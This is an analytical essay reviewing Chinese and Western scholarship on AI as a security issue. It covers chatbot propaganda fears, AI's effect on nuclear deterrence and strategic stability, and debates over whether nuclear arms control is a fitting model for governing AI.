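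In Zeng's account, calling AI a security matter mainly helps to get everyone to develop it, whereas securitization theory usually leads readers to expect emergency restrictions. He thought this could backfire by making Chinese AI inward-looking and nationalistic, which would hurt both the industry and China's hopes of leading the field. The United States also tends to present AI as a security problem. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examines 25 speech acts to find out what drives this tendency and how it affects policy.

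Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that ChatGPT's success made Chinese observers fear that China was losing the technological and strategic competition and that the chatbot threatened its ideology and regime. Beijing regulated generative AI to keep order at home while pushing Chinese developers to improve. Its 2023 interim rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek's success then alarmed the United States, and the race intensified. Zeng describes this as a security dilemma.

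The idea fits the competition over AI capability well. It fits China's fear for its regime less well, because Chinese rules on what chatbots may say do not obviously threaten Americans. DeepSeek is also a private company, and its success may not have been a response to official fear of ChatGPT.

Still, the problem is harder to solve when the usual account also includes the regime's security. Reassuring a rival about weapons is already difficult, and it is harder to reassure Beijing about a chatbot that alarms it simply by answering political questions freely. Even if Washington promised not to use ChatGPT for propaganda, it could hardly guarantee that the model's answers would fit the Communist Party's view of history.

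The two fears also place conflicting demands on Chinese policy. Catching up calls for more data, more users and room to experiment, while protecting the official ideology calls for filters, reviews and legal liability. Huang and Yao recommend both but say little about which should take priority.

### The regime and the voter

Western researchers now describe the same danger in Chinese models. *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that DeepSeek censors itself in real time and stores user data beyond democratic oversight. Huang and Yao had similarly complained that ChatGPT carried a hidden slant and could leak sensitive data. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, examines Chinese models including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. It notes that researchers have only just begun to investigate how chatbots influence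 people's views and decisions, such as how they vote.

So the two literatures share largely the same technical worries: cheap and fluent text, convincing fakes, messages fitted to the individual, and foreign companies that control both the answers and the data. Both also have less evidence that any of this persuades people than their tone suggests. Some Western work does at least test the models' output. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* gives Chinese and Western chatbots identical prompts on sensitive subjects to see whether the Party's priorities shape the answers. Huang and Yao could have run the same test on ChatGPT.

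Western and Chinese scholars want to protect different things, and the difference is clearest when a chatbot gives an accurate answer that embarrasses the government. Western researchers who study election interference would not normally consider this an attack, because voters need such information to judge their leaders. Under Zhang and Xu's definition, the same answer could be a threat if it weakened support for the political system. Western researchers also want voters to be able to remove a government without foreign manipulation, whereas Chinese political security includes keeping the existing regime in place.

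Zhang and Xu blur this difference when they use American examples. A deepfake that ruins a candidate harms American voters by distorting their choice. Zhang and Xu cite such harm to show that AI can destabilize a political system, then apply the lesson to China, where the ruling party does not face competitive national elections.

The scholars want to protect the public as well as the regime. Zhang and Xu want to protect privacy and informed consent, and they object to algorithms that label some users as low-value and so reduce their chances of taking part in politics. Huang and Yao worry about fraud and unemployment. The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, argues that the Chinese government has adopted a definition of AI safety that ranks regime security above human wellbeing. That is too simple as a description of the scholars, but they rarely consider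 what should happen when the public's interest in knowing something conflicts with the government's interest in keeping it quiet.

### After DeepSeek

Carnegie Endowment researchers suggested in July 2025 that strong Chinese models could increase these fears rather than ease them. They found that Beijing favours growth when it feels technologically weak and reasserts ideological control when it feels strong. From 2017 to early 2020, for example, it invested heavily in AI and regulated it very little. If this pattern holds, Beijing is likely to pay more attention to ideology as Chinese AI succeeds.

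Scholars have continued to write about the subject. Jia and Wang, who were fairly unworried about AI's effect on nuclear stability in 2020, published a more pessimistic article in 2025 on generative AI and "cognitive warfare" (认知战), the attempt to influence how an opponent's people think. They argue that generative AI makes such campaigns more effective because it produces a great deal of material quickly. They also think it changes the nature of these campaigns, since the messages can evolve faster than human writers could manage and can pollute the information environment for years. They say this will deepen divisions between countries and increase the risk of conflict. They write of various international actors gaining these abilities, so their account focuses less than Huang and Yao's on American power over a weaker China.

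Officials also remain worried. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI in a magazine run by China's internet regulator. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) quotes his warning that adversaries' abuse of AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security". Zhang and Xu had used nearly the same categories almost four years earlier. Chen described hostile forces using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and divide society.

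*La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Halter, 2026) contrasts Chen's article with calls that month by American AI executives to slow the most advanced research. Halter writes that Chinese technology bosses and leaders had been quieter about runaway development, and that the Party was mainly worried about its control of the political process. Chen did discuss other dangers, including AI that finds flaws in computer systems and writes malware. He also warned that countries ahead in AI could use national security as an excuse to restrict technology and monopolise standards, so DeepSeek's success had evidently not removed the fear of dependence.

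As the minister responsible for counter-intelligence, Chen has good reason to stress hostile forces, and his article alone cannot show that concern has grown across the government. It does show that the concern persisted as China made technical progress. Chen describes innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement", and does not call for a halt to AI development (Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026).

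A good Chinese model solves only part of the problem that Huang and Yao described. It replaces the foreign designer with a company that Beijing can regulate, but it also gives many more people in China access to persuasive text. Cowhig reports that over 500 million people there had used AI applications by mid-2026. The same models can help the authorities monitor these people. According to csloh's summary, Fu Xiaoqiang of CICIR argues that AI strengthens state oversight despite its risks.

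## AI, nuclear weapons and strategic stability

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. A country that could still devastate its attacker after a nuclear strike has a "second-strike capability", and when two rivals both have one, neither has much reason to strike first. Chinese scholars disagree about whether AI threatens this arrangement. The pessimists fear that AI will help the United States find and destroy China's nuclear forces, or that it will lead the two countries into a nuclear war neither intended.

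Ding and Jiang give the fullest version of the pessimistic case, using two ideas from classical deterrence theory. Arms race stability is low when one side's new weapons prompt the other to build more, and crisis stability is low when a first nuclear strike would bring a clear advantage. Their account of the arms race applies to military AI in general, but the threat they see to crisis stability is specifically nuclear.

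### Finding the missiles

Part of China's nuclear force relies on movement to survive, with missiles carried on trucks and in submarines. Ding and Jiang fear that AI will let the United States track these weapons by analyzing satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals. Their most detailed example is a system in which stealth drones drop sensors, and software turns the readings into a constantly updated picture of where mobile missiles are based and how they patrol.

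Missile defence adds to the problem, because a system too weak to stop a full Chinese attack might still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. Ding and Jiang point to Pathfinder, an AI system that sifts radar data for the commands defending North America. So far it has proved effective against small drones, which is far from showing that it could help stop ballistic missiles.

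Other pessimists think the United States would not need to find every missile. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) translates an article in which Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua argue that AI only has to weaken the credibility of retaliation. A leader who doubts that the missiles would survive comes under pressure to fire them early.

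Jia and Wang reply that finding another great power's nuclear weapons is much harder in practice than in theory. They argue that better surveillance would still not fundamentally change how many weapons survive an attack, and that AI does little to help missile defences stop the surviving weapons.

The two sides sometimes use the same evidence. Ding and Jiang cite a University of Missouri team that trained a neural network to find Chinese missile sites in satellite images as a sign of what AI can do for military intelligence. Zhu and colleagues cite the team's study when presenting the hopeful view that better detection would help countries monitor each other's silos and prompt them to harden their own. But the sites in the study were for surface-to-air missiles, which shoot down aircraft. Finding them doesn't show that AI can track a truck-mounted nuclear missile, and neither article estimates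 how many launchers the United States could track, or for how long.

### Less time and too much trust

The second danger is speed. Ding and Jiang cite a report that a Carnegie Mellon University team used AI, satellites and existing networks to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Faster analysis could give leaders more time to check a warning, but they expect the pace of war to rise as well. A commander short of time and overloaded with data will then hand part of the decision to AI. Yet they are more hopeful about China's own systems, and recommend better Chinese early warning partly because it would allow more time for a decision.

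They also doubt that keeping a "human in the loop", as American policy requires, will help much. People forgive machines more readily than they forgive other people, stop checking output that is usually right, and assume that a new system has inherited the old one's safeguards. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli system that picked out suspected militants for bombing in Gaza. Its operators said they added little beyond approval and treated its output almost as a human decision.

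Ding and Jiang go too far in calling this dependence unavoidable. Lavender's operators approved targets routinely, whereas a decision to launch nuclear weapons would be exceptional. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. But he had reasons to distrust the system, including that it showed only a handful of missiles, and a system that had been right for years would be harder to overrule.

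### Errors, tricks and mixed forces

Such a system could be wrong for several reasons. There is very little data on nuclear crises to train it on. An enemy could forge radar signals or interfere with communications. Ding and Jiang add that American developers may build their hostility towards China into the software, making it more likely to recommend an attack. They give no example of this, and they don't consider whether Chinese developers might do the same.

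Deception is also a natural defence for the weaker side. Zhu and colleagues note that a country worried about its missiles may attack the sensors used to find them, or try to fool the AI that analyses the sensor data. These tactics protect the missiles but make the country's behaviour harder to predict in a crisis.

The problem gets worse when nuclear and conventional forces share bases, aircraft or communications, which specialists call entanglement. Ding and Jiang warn that AI may be unable to distinguish a conventional attack on such a site from an attempt to destroy nuclear weapons. In *从冷战经验到大国竞争* (2025), Ge Hanwen of the National University of Defense Technology accuses the United States of deliberately blurring the two kinds of force through "nuclear-conventional integration", a concept he says makes nuclear use easier. His complaint could also apply to China, whose DF-26 missile can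 carry either kind of warhead.

A conventional war could also become nuclear without any technical failure, because one side is winning or losing. Huang (2020), in *智能武器*, expects countries that lead in military AI to threaten nuclear use more readily, to gain an overall advantage. A country losing an AI-driven war might turn to small battlefield nuclear weapons to regain the initiative locally.

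### Compound strategic stability

In these arguments, stability depends on weapons and the people who control them. Cai and Dai (2022), in *The Impact Path of Artificial Intelligence on Shaping the Composite Strategic Stability*, use a broader concept, "compound strategic stability" (复合战略稳定). Ding and Jiang, who borrow Cai and Dai's classification of the field, contrast it with older versions. The classical version covers nuclear forces, and a later military version adds space, cyber and hypersonic weapons. The compound version also includes economic interdependence, contacts between the two societies, political trust, crisis management and the international environment.

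AI could affect stability in several ways, and Cai and Dai think some of them are helpful. An AI-supported command system could give leaders fuller information, simulate both sides' deployments and estimate the probabilities of possible outcomes, which might help leaders make fewer blunders.

The harmful routes mostly involve misjudgement. One side may misread the purpose of an action by the other's AI system. An accident, or someone tampering with an autonomous weapon, may produce a false signal. Algorithms and automated accounts may also spread political disinformation that pushes leaders towards conflict. The disinformation route shows the advantage of the compound approach, because a theory based only on warhead numbers has no obvious place for propaganda. It also connects nuclear risk with the fears about public opinion that ChatGPT raised.

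Cai and Dai are nevertheless fairly calm about nuclear weapons. They expect AI to affect conventional deterrence more than nuclear deterrence in the short term, because the data needed to find and target nuclear forces is limited and hard to analyse. They argue that enough weapons would survive a first strike and get past missile defences to cause unacceptable losses, so AI gives no major power a motive to attack first or change its nuclear strategy. Three years earlier, Cai had written that the world might already have entered a new cold war driven by AI.

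Ding and Jiang object that compound theory is loose, and that nearly every study using it still puts nuclear weapons at the centre. They have a point, since it is hard to say how much trade would make up for a vulnerable missile force, even if one accepts that trade and trust make war less likely. Still, the concept is part of a broader change in Chinese writing on strategic stability. Kaufman and Waidelich (2023), in *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence*, examined Chinese writings, particularly those from 2017 to 2022, and found that new technology appeared to be changing how Chinese writers defined strategic stability and its relation to deterrence.

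### How far the experts agree

Su and Yuan, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compiled their annotated bibliography for the European Leadership Network, a London-based security organisation. It translates passages from dozens of Chinese works and is the easiest way for an English reader to see the disagreement. Zhang Dongdong warns of "unilateral guaranteed destruction", in which one side can disarm the other. Zhang thinks some states will seek that ability as a bargaining tool even if they never intend to use it. By contrast, Jia and Wang expect little to change, as do Cai and Dai.

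Su and Yuan report this split, then conclude that there is overall confidence that strategic stability can be maintained. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the many alarmed passages they translate. The bibliography was not meant to be a representative sample, so it cannot show which camp is larger. Some of the alarm also comes from foreign scholarship. Two military analysts, for example, base their list of nuclear uses for AI on an article by the British scholar James Johnson.

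There is more agreement that a human should make the final decision. Su and Yuan call this "a general consensus" among policy experts, academics and some military officers. They cite only a 2019 *PLA Daily* article for the claim, but several of the translated authors say much the same. Wu Xiaolong, Shi Shaozhu and Xia Liangbin, however, list giving nuclear launchers more autonomy as one way of combining AI with nuclear weapons. They consider this technically feasible, and name reliability, law and public morality, and the military's own trust as the main obstacles.

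The Communist Party's insistence on commanding the armed forces may be a stronger safeguard than any of these writings. Su and Yuan suggest that it could reduce some of the risks, and a leadership that guards its control over generals has good reason not to let software make nuclear decisions. However, little is public about China's own systems, and the Chinese authors write mainly about other countries' programmes.

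### Why China and the United States worry about different things

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. If it keeps that promise, it can retaliate only with the weapons that survive a nuclear attack. SIPRI estimated that China had about 600 warheads in January 2025, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile. The Chinese force is growing quickly, but if each country gained the same new ability to find the other's missiles, a larger share of China's force would still be at risk.

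The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and its weapons are spread across silos, bombers and a large submarine fleet. Americans therefore worry less about losing their deterrent than about a false alarm or a rival that lets a machine decide whether to launch. Examples in Ding and Jiang's notes include a 2023 bill in Congress to block nuclear launches by autonomous AI and a 2024 appeal by an American official to China and Russia not to give AI control of their nuclear weapons. Such appeals can seem irrelevant to a Chinese strategist because they leave the United States free to use AI to hunt for Chinese missiles.

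The two worries are connected. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a paper in the Texas National Security Review, argues that the more confident a country is in its second-strike forces, the less likely it should be to take dangerous risks with nuclear AI. If so, an American breakthrough in tracking missiles could push China towards the hasty automation that Americans fear.

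Some of the Chinese countermeasures that Ding and Jiang describe could alarm Washington. They write that China is responding to American military AI by making its nuclear forces more mobile and better hidden, which threatens nobody. But they say it is also developing new weapons to weaken the United States' nuclear-related surveillance, its command and communications, and its ability to carry out a nuclear strike. An American president who lost those systems in a conventional war might well think that a nuclear attack was coming. Their article warns that the United States could cause this same kind of misunderstanding.

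### Three routes to rules

Zhu and colleagues group proposals for controlling military AI into three routes. In the first, great powers restrain themselves or negotiate, as Washington and Moscow did over nuclear weapons, though Su and Jia reject this analogy as too simple. The powers might sign a treaty, adopt a non-binding code of conduct, or agree among themselves to limit a particular weapon. Some advocates would allow "defensive" autonomous weapons, meaning those with short range, little ammunition and limited autonomy.

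The second route is a ban promoted by campaigners. Seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012, hoping to repeat the success of the treaty against landmines. Zhu and colleagues doubt they can, because governments still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, a problem that landmines did not pose. Autonomous weapons are also more useful to armies than landmines, and campaigners have no equivalent of the photographs of landmine victims that moved the public.

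The third route is pressure from the people who build the technology. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone video for the Pentagon, and the company decided not to renew it. Zhu and colleagues think such pressure can steer research away from dangerous uses, but they expect nationalism and money to divide the engineers.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that no route will dominate soon, partly because governments can easily escape moral pressure. A state can claim that better technology will make its weapons more law-abiding, or put autonomous weapons deep in the ocean, far from civilians. They prefer agreements about specific situations, such as an AI-guided attack on troops near a dam that could flood the people living below it. This is more practical than waiting for an agreed definition, though they admit nobody yet knows how to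 verify such promises.

### The Lima statement

The suggestion that China and the United States both refuse to hand nuclear command to AI more or less became official policy on 16 November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also spoke of developing military AI prudently and responsibly. Each government published its own account of the meeting, and neither set out a way to check compliance.

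The statement does not define "human control", a term Chinese and American experts have since worked on in their glossaries. A president who has several minutes to question a warning controls the decision in a different sense from one who approves a machine's recommendation in seconds. The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not mention AI that analyses early warnings, suggests targets or searches for the other side's submarines, and it does not rule out conventional attacks on nuclear forces.

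Some Chinese scholars had asked for much more than the Lima statement provides. Long Kun and Xu Nengwu, in a 2022 article that Su and Yuan translate, wanted the nuclear powers to ban AI from nuclear command systems and to keep nuclear weapons off AI-enabled unmanned vehicles. Luo Xi had proposed in 2019 that states promise not to initiate attacks on each other's nuclear infrastructure with autonomous weapons. Her proposal would do more than the Lima statement for a country with a small arsenal, because it limits what an adversary may attack.

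Chinese work published since the Lima statement gives reasons to see it as a modest start. Ding and Jiang (2025) direct their argument about excessive trust in machines at the Pentagon's policy, but it also applies to Lima. If people routinely accept what the software recommends, both governments could keep their promise and still have a machine effectively making the choice. The promise also does not bind countries outside the main rivalry, and Cai and Zhang (2025), in *Unintended Beneficiaries of Military AI*, ask how those countries' choices about military AI reshape strategic stability.

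Researchers at Tsinghua still treat it as an open question whether AI will strengthen strategic stability or make miscalculation more likely. Tsinghua CISS raised the question in a podcast recorded at the 14th World Peace Forum, after the two governments had resumed talks on AI.

### What China would ban

China sounds stricter than the United States on autonomous weapons because it has said it would support a ban, but the ban would cover very little. In a 2022 working paper for United Nations talks, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features: it is lethal, it operates without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions or targets, and it learns from its surroundings, expanding its abilities beyond what people expected.

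Hardly any army would want a weapon that kills regardless of target and that nobody can stop. The first trait would already make it illegal under the laws of war, and the second would endanger its owner. Acceptable weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy" as long as they remain under human control, so a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own could escape the ban if an operator could call it off.

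Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, whom Su and Yuan translate, say arms control is more likely to succeed when a weapon has limited military value but terrible consequences, and very unlikely to succeed when the weapon could decide a war. This general rule fits this case well, because China's five features describe weapons of the first kind. The result also resembles the "prudent but accommodative" approach that Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, find in Chinese AI policy generally.

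Chinese scholars have noticed the "considerable ambiguity" in China's position, which, according to one passage in the bibliography, weakens the country's influence over international rules. The same passage cites unofficial reports that China once supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. Su and Yuan think China is unlikely to propose any limit on developing military AI, given how fast it is adding AI to its own forces.

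Western governments don't have a single position. The United States has resisted a new treaty and relies on existing law, backed by each country's own legal reviews of new weapons. Chinese officials doubt that such reviews achieve much. Wang Meili and Du Chenjie suspect that Washington joins the international talks partly to gain time to build a lead. France, Germany and several other European states have proposed banning weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulating the rest, which on paper is close to China's division. Campaigners and some smaller states want much broader prohibitions, including on weapons that target people.

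China and the United States differ less in practice than in their diplomacy. Both accept considerable autonomy in weapons and want to decide for themselves how much human control is enough. China could make its support for a ban more meaningful by dropping the requirement that a prohibited weapon be impossible to stop once activated, because the ban could then cover weapons that armies might buy.

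## The argument against treating AI like nuclear technology

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University think nuclear arms control is the wrong starting point for managing AI. In the title of their 2025 article, they call the nuclear comparison a "trap". They accept that AI could threaten international security, but they don't think governments should therefore control it as they control nuclear technology.

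Critics of the nuclear comparison are arguing against prominent figures. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) urged Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss AI in private, arguing that only the United States and China could train the most sophisticated models. In the longer run, they wanted an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio favors restricting access to the most powerful systems and imagines a cross between the IAEA and CERN, the European physics laboratory. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, UN Secretary-General Guterres (2023) welcomed calls for a new UN body modeled on organizations such as the IAEA.

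Kissinger and Allison, Guterres, and Bengio are all more careful than Su and Jia suggest. Kissinger and Allison call the differences between AI and nuclear weapons "at least as significant as the similarities". They point out that companies lead AI development, that software is hard to count or observe, and that AI advances too fast for negotiations that take decades. Guterres also mentioned the UN's civil aviation agency and its climate science panel as models, and warned that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can cross borders almost without trace. The only systems Bengio would restrict access to are superhuman ones that nobody has shown to be safe.

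Su and Jia also say that Guterres borrowed the idea from Kissinger and Allison, but he spoke in July 2023 and Kissinger and Allison's article came out that October. In June, Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* had already reported that Guterres and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, were proposing such an agency, so the idea did not come only from Cold War strategists.

### How AI differs from nuclear technology

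Su and Jia think AI and nuclear technology differ greatly in how they spread. International relations scholars often assume that a country rises by being first to master a "leading" technology, as Britain did with steam-powered textile production, and on that view AI and the bomb fall into the same category. Against this, Su and Jia cite Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who argues that how widely a technology spreads through an economy also matters. Electrification, for example, took about 50 years to raise productivity.

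Nuclear technology came mostly from secret, tightly controlled laboratories and has a limited set of uses. AI developers rely much more on shared code, and nobody can predict which uses will make AI valuable. Su and Jia think AI is more like solar power than nuclear power, a contrast they borrow from Denis Hayes, who organised the first Earth Day in 1970. Hayes argued that nuclear power needs a centralised authority because its free spread would do irreparable harm, while solar power suits loosely organised users.

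The risks also differ. A nuclear regulator knows what could go wrong but not where, which Su and Jia call a problem of unequal information. With AI, they see "common ignorance" (共同无知), in which no regulator, company or user can foresee which harms will appear or where. This makes cooperation between rivals harder. Nuclear powers could compete and still agree that other states should not get the bomb, but rivals in AI have no agreed danger of that kind.

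Finally, a centralised authority controls nuclear technology, while AI governance is a "regime complex" (机制复合体), a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. The European Union, the United States, Britain and China are trying different rules, and Su and Jia see little reason to expect these to converge.

"Common ignorance" is the most interesting idea in this argument, but it is only partly right. It relies on comparing a mature technology with a young one. Bengio notes that scientists went ahead with the first atomic test in 1945 despite uncertainty about whether it might ignite the atmosphere, so early nuclear risk involved common ignorance too. Some AI risks are also now well understood. A company that has tested its model's hacking skills knows something its government may not. Disclosure rules or inspections could help with this unequal information.

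The point about patchwork governance is even weaker. AI has no central authority partly because governments have not agreed to create one, and the IAEA did not exist until 1957.

### The "disruptive technology" and "Cold War" errors

Su and Jia trace the comparison to two errors. One is the "disruptive technology" error (颠覆性技术误区), in which people group AI with nuclear technology because each stands out from the other technologies of its time. But two technologies can both stand out without resembling each other, and lessons from one may not apply to the other.

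Su and Jia expect the mistaken comparison between AI and nuclear weapons to do practical harm. It gives AI some of the bomb's political importance, so they blame it for securitizing AI and discouraging open release. Less openness would also widen the gap between states with and without advanced AI. Governments may put so much money into AI that they neglect whatever comes next. Few people foresaw AI's present importance before 2022, so Su and Jia doubt that anyone can pick the next breakthrough. Their warning about overinvestment could apply to China's own spending, though they don't say so.

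The "Cold War" error (冷战误区) is to treat China and the United States like the two Cold War superpowers. The American and Soviet blocs hardly traded with each other, whereas China and the United States depend on each other's economies and supply chains, and many other states matter today too. Su and Jia fear that talk of a new Cold War will be self-fulfilling, persuading both governments that they have to "win" in AI and so helping to start an arms race.

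Su and Jia also argue that Cold War methods suit AI badly. Inspectors could watch for large facilities and scarce uranium and plutonium, but AI depends on algorithms, data and chips, many of which cross borders easily. Their example is an American rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, that restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who has them run the model). Su and Jia predicted that the rule would only push its targets to develop their own technology, and they took DeepSeek's open release as a sign that blockades don't work.

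One of their arguments is that proposing a nuclear-style treaty for AI could speed up the race it is meant to prevent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 restricted states that had not yet tested a nuclear weapon. If governments expect a similar treaty for AI, those that are behind have a reason to build as much as they can before it arrives.

Su and Jia attribute misleading analogies partly to honest mistakes and partly to people choosing comparisons that support policies they already favour. They accuse American hawks of promoting the Cold War comparison to build support for a hard line on China. They don't examine their own position for the same bias. China is the main target of American chip controls, and its companies publish many of the leading open models, so it benefits if non-proliferation looks unsuitable for AI. That doesn't make their argument wrong, but by their own account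 it is a reason to check it carefully.

### Learning to live with uncertainty

As a first step, Su and Jia want scholars to return to the technology itself and take the security politics out of it. Scholars would find uncertainty everywhere. Nobody fully understands how neural networks learn, and developers adjust them largely by experience. The resources AI needs can also change; computing power, for example, was not a bottleneck until large language models appeared. Su and Jia think people should learn to live with this uncertainty, because it is normal in international security.

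Su and Jia argue that scholars should reassure the public. They cite research suggesting that people fear AI mainly because of what experts have told them, since no real disaster has occurred. They worry that a frightened public will push its government towards a more aggressive foreign policy. So they suggest calmer comparisons, including the internet, biotechnology, steam engines, food safety and electricity, which they take from Fu Ying's 2019 article. They also mention aspartame and polyethylene, which, like AI, go into many other products. They want experts to separate present risks from distant ones, so that superintelligence does not dominate the discussion.

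Policymakers should decide openly, consult more widely and avoid acting out of fear. Su and Jia hope that dialogue will turn countries' separate experiments in regulation into a global system.

This is the least convincing part of the article. If nobody can foresee AI's risks, experts have no good basis for telling the public that its fears are exaggerated. Biotechnology is also an odd comparison for reassuring people, because governments restrict work on dangerous pathogens. Bengio cites the global regime for biological agents as proof that rules can work without naming every pathogen in advance, so our inability to foresee AI's risks can equally support precaution. Su and Jia never say what to do if a particular model turns out to be dangerous.

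### When a few companies have the best models

Su and Jia wrote soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, a very good time for their claim that AI spreads through openness. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found that the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, was smallest at about that time. It later put the gap at roughly eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions and four to six months on public ones.

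Other estimates are shorter. Epoch AI, a research group, measured an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in hacking and other cyber skills at six to seven months. All these figures compare public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

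The most advanced AI is therefore more closed than Su and Jia describe, and a government could inspect the handful of companies involved. But these companies' lead is very short by nuclear standards. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the American bomb, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, and Kissinger and Allison count only nine nuclear-armed states almost eight decades later. Controls on the leading AI companies can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months, but they can't prevent it, as non-proliferation is meant to do. The delay is still useful if people spend it preparing, for instance by repairing vulnerable software.

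### Does wide diffusion weaken the case for control?

Like Su and Jia, Bengio starts from the fact that nuclear material is hard to get and few people can operate the weapons, while anyone can download software. But he reaches the opposite conclusion, that AI's accessibility makes it more dangerous. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says that open models help his safety research and spread power more widely, but also that users can delete the code that enforces safety conditions or retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

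Bengio disagrees with Su and Jia less than it seems, because he is writing about how much protection society needs and they are writing about whether one kind of protection can work. Wide diffusion makes safeguards more necessary but also nearly impossible to apply after a dangerous model is out.

An experiment listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page shows both effects. Researchers gave the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. No inspector can recall the copies of the model already on people's computers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, so export controls have to work at the right chokepoints.

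The best time to act is therefore before publication. Su and Jia treat openness as part of AI's nature, but companies decide whether to publish each model. A government could let companies publish nearly everything and require them to test, delay or withhold the few models with dangerous abilities. The article's warnings about lost innovation would then apply to much less of the field.

### Open models as a security question

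The securitization that Su and Jia predicted has arrived in Washington, though not in the way they expected. After the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Trump administration reportedly revived a push to ban Chinese models, though a ban would be almost impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded (Uko, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington "debated a ban and declined it".

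By November officials were discussing a milder plan that would require companies to say on their websites if they used Chinese AI, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

In a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and others, the chairmen compared Chinese open-weight models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American telephone networks because it was cheap and worked well, and which Congress later paid to remove. Su and Jia had expected opponents of openness to worry about giving technology to an enemy, but the chairmen were worried about depending on an enemy's technology.

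This supports the claim that people choose analogies to suit their politics. But if officials can present AI as a threat by comparing it with phone equipment, the proposed remedy of persuading them to drop the nuclear comparison won't achieve much. The effect on openness was also unexpected, because the House Homeland Security Committee complained that the United States had no competitive open-weight model of its own and recommended building an "American Alternative". Fear of a rival can lead a government to promote open models as well as restrict them, much as Zeng found that treating AI as a security matter in China mainly encouraged people to develop it.

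### Western critics and a survey of the analogy

Several Western authors reached conclusions similar to Su and Jia's. Chatham House argued in 2023 that the nuclear parallel was distorting the debate on regulation. Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) found some useful lessons in the comparison but stressed the differences. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* asked how Washington could persuade Beijing to help build a non-proliferation system for AI while American export controls targeted China.

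*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, makes the most similar argument. Su and Jia name Horowitz as one of the scholars whose years of work on nuclear issues incline them towards the comparison, but that background evidently doesn't always lead scholars to favour it. Horowitz and Kahn explain more precisely why nuclear controls work. The nuclear system is an export cartel, which works only if outsiders cannot get what it controls elsewhere. This is true of enriched uranium, but only partly true of chips, and only for a limited time. Even an old, crude bomb also transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

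Horowitz and Kahn would rely on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, a more concrete plan than Su and Jia's. They concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, although they call the idea unproven. Much of their disagreement with Bengio depends on whether such a system is coming, and how soon.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, gives the best defence of the comparison. She reviewed 43 English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that many of the lessons don't require the two technologies to be alike. Some lessons are warnings, such as the Soviet Union's rejection in 1946 of an American plan for international control of atomic energy that it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. This suggests that rivals will also reject an AI agreement that locks in one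 country's lead. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful, and by that standard Su and Jia make good use of the analogy too.

Hatz also shows that academics who use the analogy are less naive than Su and Jia imply. Most avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, and many doubt that anyone could simply copy the IAEA. Some expect the same kind of "regime complex" that Su and Jia describe. But her sample probably favours the analogy, because she left out works that made no recommendations or did not examine a nuclear case in enough depth.

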